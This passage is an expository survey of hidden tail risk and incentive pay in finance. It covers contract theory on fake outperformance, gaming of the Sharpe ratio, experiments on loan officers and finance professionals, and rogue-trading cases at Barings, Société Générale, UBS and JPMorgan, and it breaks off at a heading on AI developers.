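Deferring pay makes the manager wait to see whether the disaster happens. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund receives nothing for ten years and then 20 percent of the gain above a benchmark that doubles in that time. A manager who fakes outperformance of 3 percent a year has a 74 percent chance of collecting $13.8 million and a 26 percent chance of collecting nothing. The scheme is still attractive because it costs very little to set up.

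Clawback has a similar weakness, because it recovers the least from managers who hide the rarest disasters. In the example with a zero benchmark, suppose investors can recover every fee if the fund collapses within five years. Expected fees over that period fall from $8.2 million to $6.6 million when the yearly chance of ruin is 10 percent, but only from $1.92 million to $1.84 million when it is 2 percent.

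Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund doesn't remove the incentive to take hidden tail risk. The bets are fair, so a manager's own stake loses nothing on average, and the fees from other investors' money are still a gain. The manager may also be able to cancel the risk to that stake by privately taking the opposite position in the options market.

Penalties look more promising, since they remove the asymmetry in pay. The manager would have to deposit the penalty in advance, because there may be nothing left to collect after a disaster. Suppose a skilled manager is certain to earn 5 percent in one year on a $100 million fund and receives a $1 million fee. An unskilled manager has a 95.2 percent chance of matching that return, and forfeits the deposit if the fund collapses.

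- The unskilled manager expects a fee of $0.952 million and has a 4.8 percent chance of losing the deposit. The job is worth taking if the deposit is below $20 million.
- The skilled manager never loses the deposit, but could have earned 5 percent on it elsewhere. The job is worth taking if the deposit is below $20 million.

The two limits are identical. Foster and Young proved that any penalty strict enough to keep out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk also keeps out skilled ones, because skilled managers have the best use for their own money and so give up the most by locking it away.

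This last result depends heavily on its assumptions. If skilled managers could not earn the same high return on their own money, a deposit would cost them less and could screen out unskilled managers. A manager who dislikes risk may also refuse to stake personal savings on a gamble, even a fair one. Foster and Young accepted that these remedies partly align the manager's interests with the investors', but objected that unskilled managers still have reason to apply.

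They compared the likely result to a used-car market in which every engine is locked in a black box and anyone can build a car that runs beautifully for a while and then breaks down. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will pay little for any of them, so the sellers of good cars may leave. A list of positions would solve the problem for a fund as simple as Oz's, since it would show the 111 contracts. In more complicated portfolios, a manager can use derivatives to get around many measures of risk, so seeing the positions helps only if investors can work out what they imply.

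### Contracts that might work

Makarov and Plantin offered a more constructive answer. In their model, neither the manager nor the investors know at first how skilled the manager is, and both learn from the returns. Skill raises returns, but a larger fund is harder to invest well. Competing investors supply money until they expect to earn nothing extra after fees, so the manager captures the full value of any skill. The manager can also secretly make trades with any pattern of gains and losses, as long as those trades add no value on average.

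Besides impatience, Makarov and Plantin identified two conditions that make gambling more tempting under short-term contracts. One is a high profit per unit of risk from real skill, because investors then give recent returns a lot of weight. The other is skill that works almost as well in a larger fund, which makes a good reputation more profitable. The model predicts that "fallen stars", who showed great promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble. In a simplified version of the model, the manager adds random noise to the premiums from selling disaster insurance so that investors cannot recognise the trade.

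In this model, a fee on gains above a high-water mark removes the temptation to gamble if investors do not move money in response to results, but it generally fails if they do. Makarov and Plantin's contract defers pay to dates that depend on the manager's cumulative performance, and adjusts the promised sum so that the manager never has a better offer elsewhere. The contract works because a gamble's effect on reputation fades as returns reveal the manager's true skill.

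This does not contradict Foster and Young, who wanted a contract that unskilled managers would turn down, whereas Makarov and Plantin's contract gives a manager whose skill everyone is still learning about no reason to gamble. The contract also needs time to work, because a manager with a 2 percent yearly chance of disaster has a 55 percent chance of finishing a 30-year career without one.

Other responses give investors more power or use competition. Kou (2015) combined a deposit of the manager's own money with a right for investors to be told when losses reach a set limit and to withdraw immediately. But investors can only use that right if losses reach the limit while the fund still has money to return, and Oz's fund goes from a profit to nearly nothing in one step.

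Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, proposed pooling the deposits of competing managers. In the penalty example, the two managers would now each deposit $21 million, and a manager whose fund collapsed would forfeit the deposit to the other. The unskilled manager would expect to lose slightly more from the deposit than the job pays. The skilled manager would still give up $1.05 million by locking the money away, the cost that made penalties useless, but would expect to recover $1 million from the other's deposit if the unskilled manager took part.

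Their proof requires that no manager can more than double the money in a single period. Otherwise, a skilled manager could give up more by making the deposit than a rival's deposit of the same size could repay. They warned that large deposits could have significant side effects, and they presented the scheme to show what is possible, not to recommend it.

### Gaming the Sharpe ratio

Many investors use the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe developed in 1966, to judge fund managers. It divides a fund's average return above the safe interest rate by the standard deviation of its returns, so a manager who earns the same average return with smaller swings gets a higher score.

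Hidden tail risk can make the ratio of average excess return to standard deviation almost meaningless. A fund with a 2 percent chance of ruin each year and a benchmark of zero gains 2.04 percent in every year that it avoids ruin. Until ruin happens, its measured standard deviation is zero, so the ratio is infinite. If the calculation included ruin at its true probability, the average return and the ratio would both be zero.

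Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues showed in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002) that a manager can raise the Sharpe ratio even when it is calculated from the true probabilities. The ratio measures risk by standard deviation, which rises with unusually good years as well as unusually bad ones. They illustrated this with imaginary analysts who always knew which shares in each industry would do best over the coming year. A fund following all of them between 1981 and 1999 would never have had a losing year, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26 because its large gains varied so much.

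A manager can therefore improve the Sharpe ratio by selling the rights to the highest returns and using the premiums to raise ordinary returns. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the effect for a share index with an expected return and volatility of 15 percent each, assuming an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Strategy over one year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.631 |
| Hold the index and sell call options | 0.731 |
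| Hold the index and sell both call and put options | 0.743 |
| Best possible combination of options | 0.748 |

None of these strategies requires skill. An index investor who sells call options gives up large gains but still bears the losses. Selling put options, which give the buyer the right to sell at an agreed price, adds further losses in a crash. The combination that scores best produces regular modest profits and an occasional disaster. The manager can also raise the score by changing leverage partway through the measurement period, which means taking much larger risks if returns so far have been below the interest rate.

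Goetzmann and colleagues connected this with Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Part of its success appears to have come from selling put options on American share indices. According to a press report, its manager said the fund could guarantee profits of 1 to 2 percent a month in flat or rising markets, and could lose money only if the shares fell by more than 30 percent. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested with Integral, lost nearly $43 million.

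In a 2007 article, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, the same four economists found that gaming can substantially improve popular scores even when trading is expensive. They also described a measure that resists gaming under certain conditions. It resembles the average of a power utility function, in which each additional gain adds less to the score and each additional loss subtracts more. Selling fairly priced disaster insurance lowers a manager's expected score on this kind of measure, but the fund will still score well until a disaster happens.

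Foster and Young contrasted these measures with pay, since their theorem rules out an equally secure fee contract. A likely reason for the difference is that a score can fall to reflect a loss of any size, but managers can repay only what they own.

### Unmeasured risks, blind spots and false records

The theorem does not depend on the manager's intentions. Foster and Young distinguished a con artist, who knows that the outperformance is fake, from an unskilled manager who believes it is real. Both can earn fees from the same strategy and ruin their investors. But why a risk stays hidden affects how it can be uncovered.

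Sometimes nobody has measured the risk. A manager may buy top-rated slices of loan bundles, trust the rating and mistake the extra return for skill. Disclosing the position does not help if the manager's superiors and everyone else who reads the disclosure trust the rating too. Someone has to ask what would happen if many borrowers defaulted together.

In other cases, the agent knows that the measure misses a risk and takes the risk for that reason. Oz is an example. Every return Oz reports is accurate, so an auditor who checks only the figures will find nothing wrong, but an investor who sees and understands the contracts will find the problem immediately.

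Results alone rarely show which of these has happened. The Swiss bank UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that its pay structure had not effectively distinguished between alpha and returns that came from cheap funding. This shows a flaw in how UBS measured performance, but not whether its traders had noticed it. Researchers have also found that many hedge funds' returns resemble those from selling put options, but Foster and Young cautioned that this does not prove that the managers are deliberately pursuing such a strategy.

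Third, the agent may falsify the records. Nick Leeson traded futures and options in Singapore for the British bank Barings and controlled the office that settled the trades. From 1992 he hid losses in an error account numbered 88888 while reporting profits to London. By the end of 1994 the hidden losses had reached £208 million.

Leeson had also sold large numbers of options on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index. He collected premiums on them and would profit if the index stayed steady. The index fell after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, and Leeson bought more and more futures, hoping it would recover. Barings collapsed in February with losses of £827 million, more than its capital, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1.

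Leeson's option sales and his larger bets after losses both appear in the models, but most of the models assume that the principal sees the true returns, and Barings did not. Its reported profits were false long before the earthquake, so a better performance measure or a longer wait for bonuses would not have been enough while Leeson controlled the records. An independent settlement office could have compared the trades in account 88888 with the exchange's records and the bank's client list, and found that the losses belonged to Barings.

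## Evidence that performance pay changes risk-taking

Barings was a single bank, so its collapse can't show how much Leeson's pay contributed to it. Comparisons of many banks are also hard to interpret, because banks choose their own bonus schemes and people who enjoy risk may look for jobs with large bonuses. Highly paid traders might therefore take more risk than others even if bonuses changed nobody's behaviour. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning pay schemes at random, and they have done so with loan officers and investment professionals, though only for small sums and short periods. Studies of real banks and funds involve far more money, but most of them find only correlations.

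### Loan officers under different bonus schemes

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, paid 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, to review real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers did not. Each session contained six files: four loans that performed well, one that went bad and one application the lender had turned down. The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each session and recorded 14,369 decisions.

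- The baseline paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining.
- The origination bonus paid 20 rupees for every approved loan, whether or not the borrower repaid.
- The high-powered scheme rewarded good loans but deducted 100 rupees for each bad one.

A loan officer who cared only about money would approve a loan under the baseline if repayment seemed more likely than default, but under the origination bonus would approve every loan without reading the files.

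Officers approved 71 percent of applications under the baseline and about 8 percentage points more under the origination bonus. The bonus cut profit per approved loan by up to 5 percent of the median loan size. Officers still turned down many applications, which Cole and colleagues took as a sign that the officers cared about their careers and reputations.

The high-powered scheme had the opposite effect. Officers read more of each file and were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that went bad. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or about 3 percent of the median loan, and total lending fell only slightly. Whether performance pay improved or damaged lending therefore depended on whether bad loans cost the officer money. The researchers assigned the schemes at random, so the differences in pay caused the differences in behaviour. Outside the laboratory, Agarwal and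 Ben-David (2012), whom Cole and colleagues cite, also found that when an American bank began to pay its loan officers for volume, they took more risk and the loans performed worse.

The officers also rated each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. These ratings did not affect their pay, and the staff running the sessions never reviewed them. Officers on the origination bonus still gave the same applicants higher ratings, by as much as 0.16 standard deviations in the main results (0.3 in the paper's introduction). A bank that paid this way could end up with worse loans that looked safer on its own records.

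Cole and colleagues could not tell why the ratings rose. Officers may have read the files less carefully and found fewer faults, although the measured drop in effort was too small to be statistically reliable. They may have raised ratings because they worried about approving a loan they had rated badly. Or they may have persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were sound, in which case the bonus distorted their judgement and they did not intend to deceive anyone.

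The experiment also tested deferred bonuses, a common proposal for reform. In some sessions, officers had to pay for each extra section of a file. With an immediate high-powered bonus, they bought about 1.2 more sections than under the baseline, but with the same bonus paid three months later, they bought about 0.5 fewer. The delay made the reward less attractive and so weakened the incentive to check. There was also some evidence that delay reduced the harm from origination bonuses. At a real bank, deferring a bonus gives losses time to appear before it is paid, but the experiment did not measure this benefit because the researchers already knew how every loan had turned out.

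To test limited liability, the researchers gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose through bad decisions. These officers' loan approval rate was about 2.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The sum was less than two hours' wages for the typical officer, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a trader's savings were at stake.

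These loans were also much easier to judge than a trader's tail risk, because one file in six was a bad loan and more than 90 percent of defaults came within five months. The experiment is good evidence that pay affects how carefully people assess ordinary risks, but no one in it could profit for years by taking a risk of rare disaster.

### Rankings among finance professionals

A fund manager who gambles to catch up with competitors may want the money, the higher rank or both. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) separated these motives in experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students.

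A 2016 draft describes the main design and the results for 204 of the professionals. Each participant started with €90 and divided it between a safe asset and a risky one in each of eight rounds. The safe asset returned 1.5 percent a round, and the risky asset returned 3.6 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 percent. Participants could also borrow at the safe rate to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset. Each had a one in five chance of receiving the final sum in cash.

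The researchers put the participants in groups of six and assigned each group to one of three conditions. In one, participants saw only their own results. In another, they also saw an anonymous ranking of the group after each round, but it had no effect on their pay. In the third, the ranking determined their pay. The top three received one half, one third and one sixth of the group's combined wealth, and the bottom three received nothing. The table gives the average share invested in the risky asset, and the volatility and expected return of a portfolio with that share.

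| Condition | Professionals | Share in the risky asset | Standard deviation per round | Expected return per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 48 | 87.8% | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Ranking without prizes | 84 | 104.1% | 16.6% | 3.7% |
| Ranking with prizes | 72 | 110.8% | 17.6% | 3.8% |

The ranking alone accounted for most of the increase. Prizes added another 6.7 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of this size, and the researchers acknowledged that bigger prizes might have had a larger effect.

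Participants who were behind took the most risk. Those in first place put about 95 percent of their wealth in the risky asset whether or not they could see the ranking. When the ranking was displayed, those in the bottom half borrowed to invest between 116 and 120 percent of their wealth. Each step down the ranking added about 5.7 percentage points to the share invested. In the published study, both rankings and prizes led underperforming professionals to take more risk, while students responded only to prizes.

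A bank that abolished bonuses but kept publishing league tables might therefore still see some of the extra risk-taking. In this experiment, though, the added risk was not necessarily harmful, because the risky asset had the higher expected return and borrowing to buy it raised average profits along with volatility. The experiment could not show whether professionals would take a bad bet to improve their rank.

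Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020), in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings*, removed this advantage and put real clients' money at stake. They recruited 805 American finance professionals and gave each a random place in a group of six, with starting wealth between $31.50 and $54. Each professional chose between a certain gain of $2.25 and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of gaining $9 and a 25 percent chance of losing $18. The gamble's average payoff was also $2.25. The certain gain could not lift anyone to a higher place, but winning the gamble moved a professional up two places and losing it moved them down four.

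Some professionals made this choice for themselves and others for clients, who had agreed in writing to bear any losses. In both cases, those who were behind took more risk than those ahead, and making the client more visible to them did not change this. Because the ranks were random, the pattern cannot come from reckless people falling behind through their earlier choices. The researchers found tentative evidence that professionals on flat pay responded less to rank when they invested for clients, which would suggest that pay and competition reinforce each other.

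Public recognition seems to matter less. In experiments with 330 professionals and 864 students, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019, *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*) found that making status public added little to the risk that underperforming professionals already took. Professionals may care more than most people about doing better than others. In a survey that accompanied the 2020 study, their stated concern for relative performance was well above that of the general population and close to that of professional athletes. The survey can't show whether finance attracts competitive people or makes people competitive.

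None of these experiments measured hidden tail risk, but one in the same field came closer. Dijk and colleagues (2014), whose study the 2016 draft describes, let students choose between assets that differed mainly in the shape of their returns. Students who were behind mostly chose assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead mostly chose assets with a small chance of a large loss. The leaders' choice resembles that of the trader who sells disaster insurance. It suggests that a manager with a good record may be more likely to take this kind of risk than one who is trying to catch up.

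### Hedge funds after a bad half-year

Hedge fund managers' fees are not assigned at random, so researchers look at what managers do when early results leave them close to a bonus or far from one, as Brown and colleagues did with mutual funds.

*The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024) uses better data than most earlier studies. Gadgil and Andrews worked at the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research and used confidential reports that hedge funds file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They found strong evidence that funds with poor results in the first half of the year became more volatile in the second. These funds borrowed more and moved money between types of asset.

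Funds with very good results in the first half of the year also became more volatile. According to a summary by the Office of Financial Research (2024), they did so through contrarian trades, which are bets against the prevailing market view. This result is more consistent with a fee that grows with outperformance than with a contest for a fixed prize, which would make leaders cautious. But good results can make managers overconfident, and an exceptional year attracts new investors, so the finding does not isolate the effect of the fee.

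The response to losses also has more than one possible explanation. A fund with $100 million of investors' money and $100 million of debt has leverage of 2, because its assets are worth twice its investors' money. If it loses $20 million, it has $180 million of assets and $80 million of investors' money, so its leverage rises to 2.25 without any decision by the manager. A turbulent market can also cause both losses in spring and high volatility in autumn. Changes in what a fund holds are better evidence of a deliberate choice, and Gadgil and Andrews found those too.

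Risk-taking also seems to depend on the time of year. Kolokolova and Mattes (2018), in *A Time to Scatter Stones, and a Time to Gather Them*, examined daily hedge fund returns and found that poorly performing funds reduced risk earlier in the year and increased it towards the end. The early reduction was stronger in funds with higher management fees and in funds whose investors could withdraw sooner. Managers with higher fees have more to lose if their fund closes, and funds whose investors can withdraw sooner are closer to closure, so this supports the models in which the threat of dismissal restrains risk. Near the end of the year, managers of poorly performing funds have less time to recover, and some appear to gamble for resurrection, mostly by increasing their exposure to the market as a whole.

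In Busse's study, the tournament effect in mutual funds disappeared when he used daily data. Kolokolova and Mattes also used daily data, and their results suggest that hedge funds do change their risk-taking with the time of year. The results also help to explain why studies of risk after losses disagree, since averaging over the whole year could hide both the caution early in the year and the gambling late in it.

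The cost of asymmetric fees is easier to measure than their effect on behaviour. Ben-David and colleagues found that performance fees took about half of hedge fund investors' combined profits. They estimated that a symmetric fee at the same average rate would have cost those investors $69.8 billion less over the 22 years. After performance and management fees, investors kept about 36 cents of each dollar their money earned above the safe interest rate.

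Performance fees were also only weakly related to performance over a fund's life. Ben-David and colleagues separated the fees that a fund's lifetime profit would have justified from those it collected on gains that later losses wiped out. The second kind averaged 0.77 percent of assets a year and was slightly higher among funds that lost money over their whole lives. This shows that managers could earn performance fees on gains that did not last, but not that the fees made them take more risk, since bad luck after good years would produce the same pattern.

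### Bonuses and trading income in banks

The closest evidence on bank traders comes from payroll records. In *Incentive pay and bank risk-taking*, Efing, Hau and colleagues (2015) studied 67 Austrian, German and Swiss banks and measured bonuses as a share of pay in their investment banking and capital market divisions. Banks with stronger incentive pay had higher but more volatile trading income. The relationship was clearest between 2003 and 2007, when incentive pay was strongest.

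Trading profits fund traders' bonuses, so a bank with a very good year will report both high trading income and high bonuses, even if the bonuses had no effect on anyone's decisions. To address this problem, Efing and colleagues used bonuses in unrelated divisions, such as retail banking, to predict how strongly each bank would reward its traders. A branch clerk's bonus does not rise because of a particular trade, so this predicted part of traders' pay should depend much less on their results. Using the predicted part, they still found a relationship between bonuses and trading income.

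This makes reverse causation less likely, but it can't rule out a common cause. A bank with aggressive management might pay large bonuses in every division and also tell its traders to take more risk. The evidence is stronger than a simple correlation but weaker than evidence from randomly assigned pay. It also concerns volatility that appears in the accounts, which a bank can see and may accept in return for higher income.

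### Bank chiefs in the 2008 crisis

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied nearly a hundred American banks. They found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and some evidence that they did worse. If badly designed pay had caused the crisis, banks whose chief executives owned more shares might have been expected to do better, since those executives had more to lose. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options, or a larger part of their pay in cash bonuses, did not do worse.

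The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis, and they lost heavily when prices collapsed. This fits better with the view that they misjudged the risk, or knew about it and thought it worth taking, than with the view that they knew disaster was coming and planned to leave with the money. Owning shares need not make an executive cautious, because shareholders may themselves want a bank to take large risks.

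In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann argued that executives' losses don't show that their pay was blameless. The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both failed in 2008, and the shares that each bank's top five executives still held lost most or all of their value. But between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns team had received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. These sums were well above the value of the shares they had held at the start, so both teams made a large net gain over the period.

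The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared banks to test whether pay before the crisis predicted results during it. Bebchuk and colleagues tracked executives at two failed firms over a nine-year period to see whether they had made money overall. An executive can lose a fortune in the final year and still have earned more over the whole period than a cautious career would have paid. That gives such an executive a motive to take risks, but Bebchuk and colleagues' study can't show that pay changed any decision, because it covers only two failed firms and has no comparison group.

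Chief executives may also be the wrong people to study. According to Cole and colleagues, Acharya, Litov and Sepe (2013) suggest that research on executive pay has produced conflicting results because it leaves out everyone else's pay. A chief executive with a large shareholding might run a bank whose traders and loan officers have strong incentives to take risks that the chief executive does not understand. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results are therefore strong evidence against blaming the crisis on chief executives' bonuses, but much weaker evidence about the trader in the example.

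### Evidence of concealment

Hidden tail risk is harder to detect than volatility. Showing that a manager concealed it is even harder, because that requires evidence of what the manager knew.

Bryan Kelly and Hao Jiang (2012) looked for hedge funds that lose money when the danger of a crash rises. As Di Maggio (2015) reports in *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps*, they found that a significant part of hedge fund returns can be viewed as payment for selling disaster insurance. Tail risk helped to explain both how returns changed over time and why some funds earned more than others. Fake alpha would produce this pattern, but so would risks that managers had disclosed and investors had accepted. The finding also does not connect the risk to the managers' fees.

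Since 2013, large American hedge fund advisers have had to report their risk exposures to regulators, and these filings offer a rare view of what managers themselves believe. *Hidden Risk* (2024), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared the filings with the funds' returns and with the movement of investors' money. The managers' views of risk contained useful information that past returns did not. When managers saw more risk than their record indicated, investors did not respond. The paper interprets this as a sign that managers were selective in what they told investors.

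When markets fell, investors withdrew money from these funds, apparently surprised by the losses. This is the most direct evidence of concealment among these studies, because it compares what managers reported to a regulator with how investors behaved. The concealment is still inferred, since the researchers did not observe conversations between managers and investors, and investors may have heard about the risk and ignored it. The researchers also found that information available to investors was enough to identify the funds before the market fell, so at least some investors could have discovered the risk.

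## Why employers tolerate rare catastrophic losses

Outside investors often can't see what a fund holds, but a trader's employer can inspect the positions, set limits and dismiss the trader. There are three likely reasons an employer would still let a trader keep taking tail risk.

- The employer has estimated the possible loss and accepts it as a cost of the business.
- Other people will bear most of the loss, so the risk is profitable for the employer.
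- The employer does not look closely while profits are good.

Better information would deter an employer who hasn't looked for the risk of a catastrophic loss, but not one who can pass the loss to others, because that employer may understand the risk perfectly and want more of it.

Accepting a rare loss can be sensible. A company that sells hurricane insurance expects some terrible years, but its business is sound if premiums cover the average claim and it holds enough money to pay. The trader in the opening example collected $3 million a year for default insurance whose fair price was about $5.5 million. A bank that compared these two figures and expected to bear the loss itself would have refused the trade.

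Banks also accept some risk of misconduct, because checks cost money and never catch everything. In 2008 UBS reviewed its defences against rogue traders, who take positions that their employer has not authorised. According to the *Final Notice* (2012), a ruling by Britain's Financial Services Authority, UBS concluded that it could not prevent unauthorised trading entirely, but found no weakness that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period. It had accepted the risk of an occasional loss, but not one as large as the $2.3 billion that a rogue trader lost in 2011.

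### When others bear the loss

Suppose a bank has $5 billion of shareholders' money and borrowed the rest of its funds. It holds a position with a 99 percent chance of gaining $1 billion this year and a 1 percent chance of losing $200 billion.

| | Good outcome (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$1 billion | −$5 billion | +$0.94 billion |
| Depositors, lenders and taxpayers | $0 | −$195 billion | −$1.95 billion |
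| Everyone together | +$1 billion | −$200 billion | −$1.01 billion |

The position destroys about $1 billion of value on average, but the shareholders gain from it because they can lose at most $5 billion. A board that understood these figures and cared only about its shareholders would keep the position, even if the possible loss were $2 trillion.

The shareholders would refuse only if they had more than $99 billion to lose. If the bank failed, they would also lose the value of its future profits, so the owners of a thriving bank have more than the $5 billion at stake and more reason to be cautious.

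Lenders can also stop this, as Jensen and Meckling pointed out, by charging more interest when they foresee the gamble. In this example they would need about $1.97 billion of extra interest in every good year, nearly twice what the position earns, so the shareholders would lose by holding it. But depositors with government insurance have little reason to check what their bank is doing. Lenders to a very large bank may expect the government to rescue it, and other lenders may be unable to see the position.

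Bebchuk and Spamann (2010), in *Regulating Bankers' Pay*, explained why the problem remains even if managers must own shares, a common proposal meant to make them suffer when the bank does. Shares in a bank that has borrowed most of its money are a highly leveraged bet on its assets. Managers who own them share in the gains but are shielded from losses that fall on everyone else who has money in the bank.

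A manager with 1 percent of the shares in the example gains $10 million in the good outcome and loses $50 million in the disaster. The position is worth an average of $9.4 million to the manager, who therefore wants to keep it, as the other shareholders do. Doubling the manager's stake doubles the average gain. If the manager instead had options to buy the same number of shares at today's price, the disaster would cost the manager nothing and the average gain would rise to $9.9 million.

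Making the manager hold the shares for longer does not help either. Suppose the bank keeps the same position for ten years and retains its profits. There is a 90 percent chance that no disaster happens and the shareholders' $5 billion grows to $15 billion. Allowing for the 10 percent chance of ruin, the manager's $50 million stake still grows to an average of about $136 million. Bebchuk made the same objection to long-term pay in the Taipei Times (2010). He asked "Long-term results for whom?" and argued that pay should also reflect what happens to the bank's other sources of capital.

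This argument fits Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. Bebchuk's *How to fix bankers' pay* says some commentators inferred that executives who lost their own fortunes in the crisis could not have taken the risks deliberately. The argument weakens that inference, because the manager in the example also loses everything in a disaster but has a good financial reason to accept the risk. An executive's ruin is therefore poor evidence of whether the executive knew about the risk.

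### Competition for traders and short careers

Even managers who want to limit risk may find it hard to change how they pay their traders. Sepe and Whitehead (2015), in *Paying for Risk*, criticised reforms that regulate executives' pay and rely on executives to restrain everyone else. They argued that competition for talented traders pushes even a well-run bank into offering bonuses that encourage risk. If a bank makes its traders share losses, they may leave for a rival that doesn't.

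The skilled trader in the earlier table of bonuses, who averages £5 million above the benchmark, expects a bonus of £0.70 million a year under the usual 10 percent contract. If the trader also had to repay 10 percent of any shortfall, the average would fall to £0.50 million. A rival offering the usual contract could then hire the trader away.

The bank could respond by adding £0.2 million to the trader's salary. That would even deter traders with no skill, who would average £0.2 million at this bank and £0.4 million at the rival. So competition alone does not force a bank to pay for gains and ignore losses. But this works only if the trader can repay, and no trader could repay a meaningful share of a $200 billion loss. Traders who dislike risk would also want more than £0.2 million to accept the change.

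Managers and supervisors have less reason to worry about a rare disaster if they expect to leave before it happens. With a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, a manager who expects to move on after five years has a 95 percent chance of leaving first, and a supervisor who expects to stay for three years has a 97 percent chance. If either of them stops the trade, the profits end immediately, and nobody will know whether the disaster would have happened. The supervisor therefore also has an incentive not to ask questions, since the answer might be a reason to stop.

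### When nobody asks where the profits come from

Three large trading losses show how much an employer can overlook. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader in Paris, had used fictitious trades to hide unauthorised positions of about €50 billion, more than the bank's market value. The bank lost €4.9 billion closing them.

A French court convicted Kerviel in 2010, sentenced him to five years in prison with two suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. In 2014 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court, upheld the conviction but annulled the damages because, as DW reported, it held the bank responsible for the losses too. The appeal court in Versailles then had to decide how much Kerviel owed.

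In 2016 a French court set the damages Jérôme Kerviel owed Société Générale at €1 million, about 0.02 percent of the bank's loss. According to Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016), the judges called Kerviel "partially responsible" and held that the loss could not have happened without the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks. Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank* quotes their finding that the bank's faults had "a major and decisive role".

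According to Mediapart, the judges treated Kerviel's criminal guilt as settled, refused his request for an independent audit of the loss, and rejected the prosecutor's recommendation to cancel the damages altogether. In *Kerviel case* (2016), Société Générale admitted weaknesses in its controls but blamed their failure on Kerviel's deliberate fraud. It noted that the prosecutor had also rejected Kerviel's claim that the bank knew about the positions. The rulings are strong evidence that the bank's checks were poor, but they don't show that this was because Kerviel's desk was making money.

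The UBS case offers better evidence on that point. Kweku Adoboli worked in London on a desk that traded exchange-traded funds. The desk's net revenue was $9 million in all of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Revenue grew several times more than the desk's risk limits did. The FSA found that the desk's managers did not ask how it was making the extra money. Nor did Product Control, the department responsible for checking profits, although the positions on record at the end of each day could not explain them.

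There were other warnings that summer.

- The desk broke its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. On one of these occasions the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit, while pointing out that it needed permission to exceed the limits.
- During August Adoboli asked Product Control to leave a total of $1.6 billion of gains and losses out of the desk's results for the time being. A junior controller agreed without properly challenging the requests.
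- The operations staff who matched the bank's records against each other found trades with nobody on the other side. They accepted Adoboli's explanations, because they saw their job as helping traders to clear up discrepancies. Some of them hoped to become traders.

Good profits probably made these people less curious, but that was not the only reason they missed the hidden trades. UBS had moved the desk to a new division in April, under a supervisor based in the United States, but reports of late and cancelled trades still went to the old supervisor. Managers had expected some increase in revenue after the move. Adoboli had also been hiding trades since December 2008, long before the jump in profits.

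UBS had also looked for this kind of problem. In a 2008 review, it noted that control staff did not challenge traders enough and suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded funds business. Two years later, the bank decided that training had fixed the first weakness and that a recent audit made the separate review unnecessary. An employer can therefore miss a risk even after looking for it, if it is too quick to treat the problem as solved.

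At JPMorgan Chase, managers could see the warnings in a case that the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined in a 2013 report. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits the bank had not lent out, and its traders in London held a large portfolio of default insurance on groups of companies. The portfolio had earned about $400 million from a single bet in late 2011. It then tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, largely because the traders sold more insurance.

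The office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of that year. In January the bank adopted a new model that cut the portfolio's measured risk by half, which ended one of the most serious breaches without reducing the portfolio. As losses grew, the traders also reported overly favourable values for their positions. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

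These three cases support the idea that employers overlook risks in profitable businesses, with two reservations. First, the cases are famous because they ended badly. Many banks have probably ignored a sudden jump in profits that turned out to be harmless, and comparing the cases with those banks would show how informative the warnings were. Second, fraud or misreporting hid part of the truth in all three cases, whereas Oz, the imaginary manager who sold disaster insurance, needed neither.

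All three banks survived and their shareholders paid for most of the damage, so the cases do not test whether banks take risks because others will bear the losses. The FSA found that no clients or other third parties lost money at UBS, and JPMorgan made a record profit of $21.3 billion in 2012. Société Générale is a partial exception because it had received a tax break of €2.2 billion on its loss, although the Versailles ruling put that tax break in doubt. Limited liability matters only when a loss exceeds the shareholders' money, as it did when Leeson's trades destroyed Barings.

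### AI developers as employers and risk-takers

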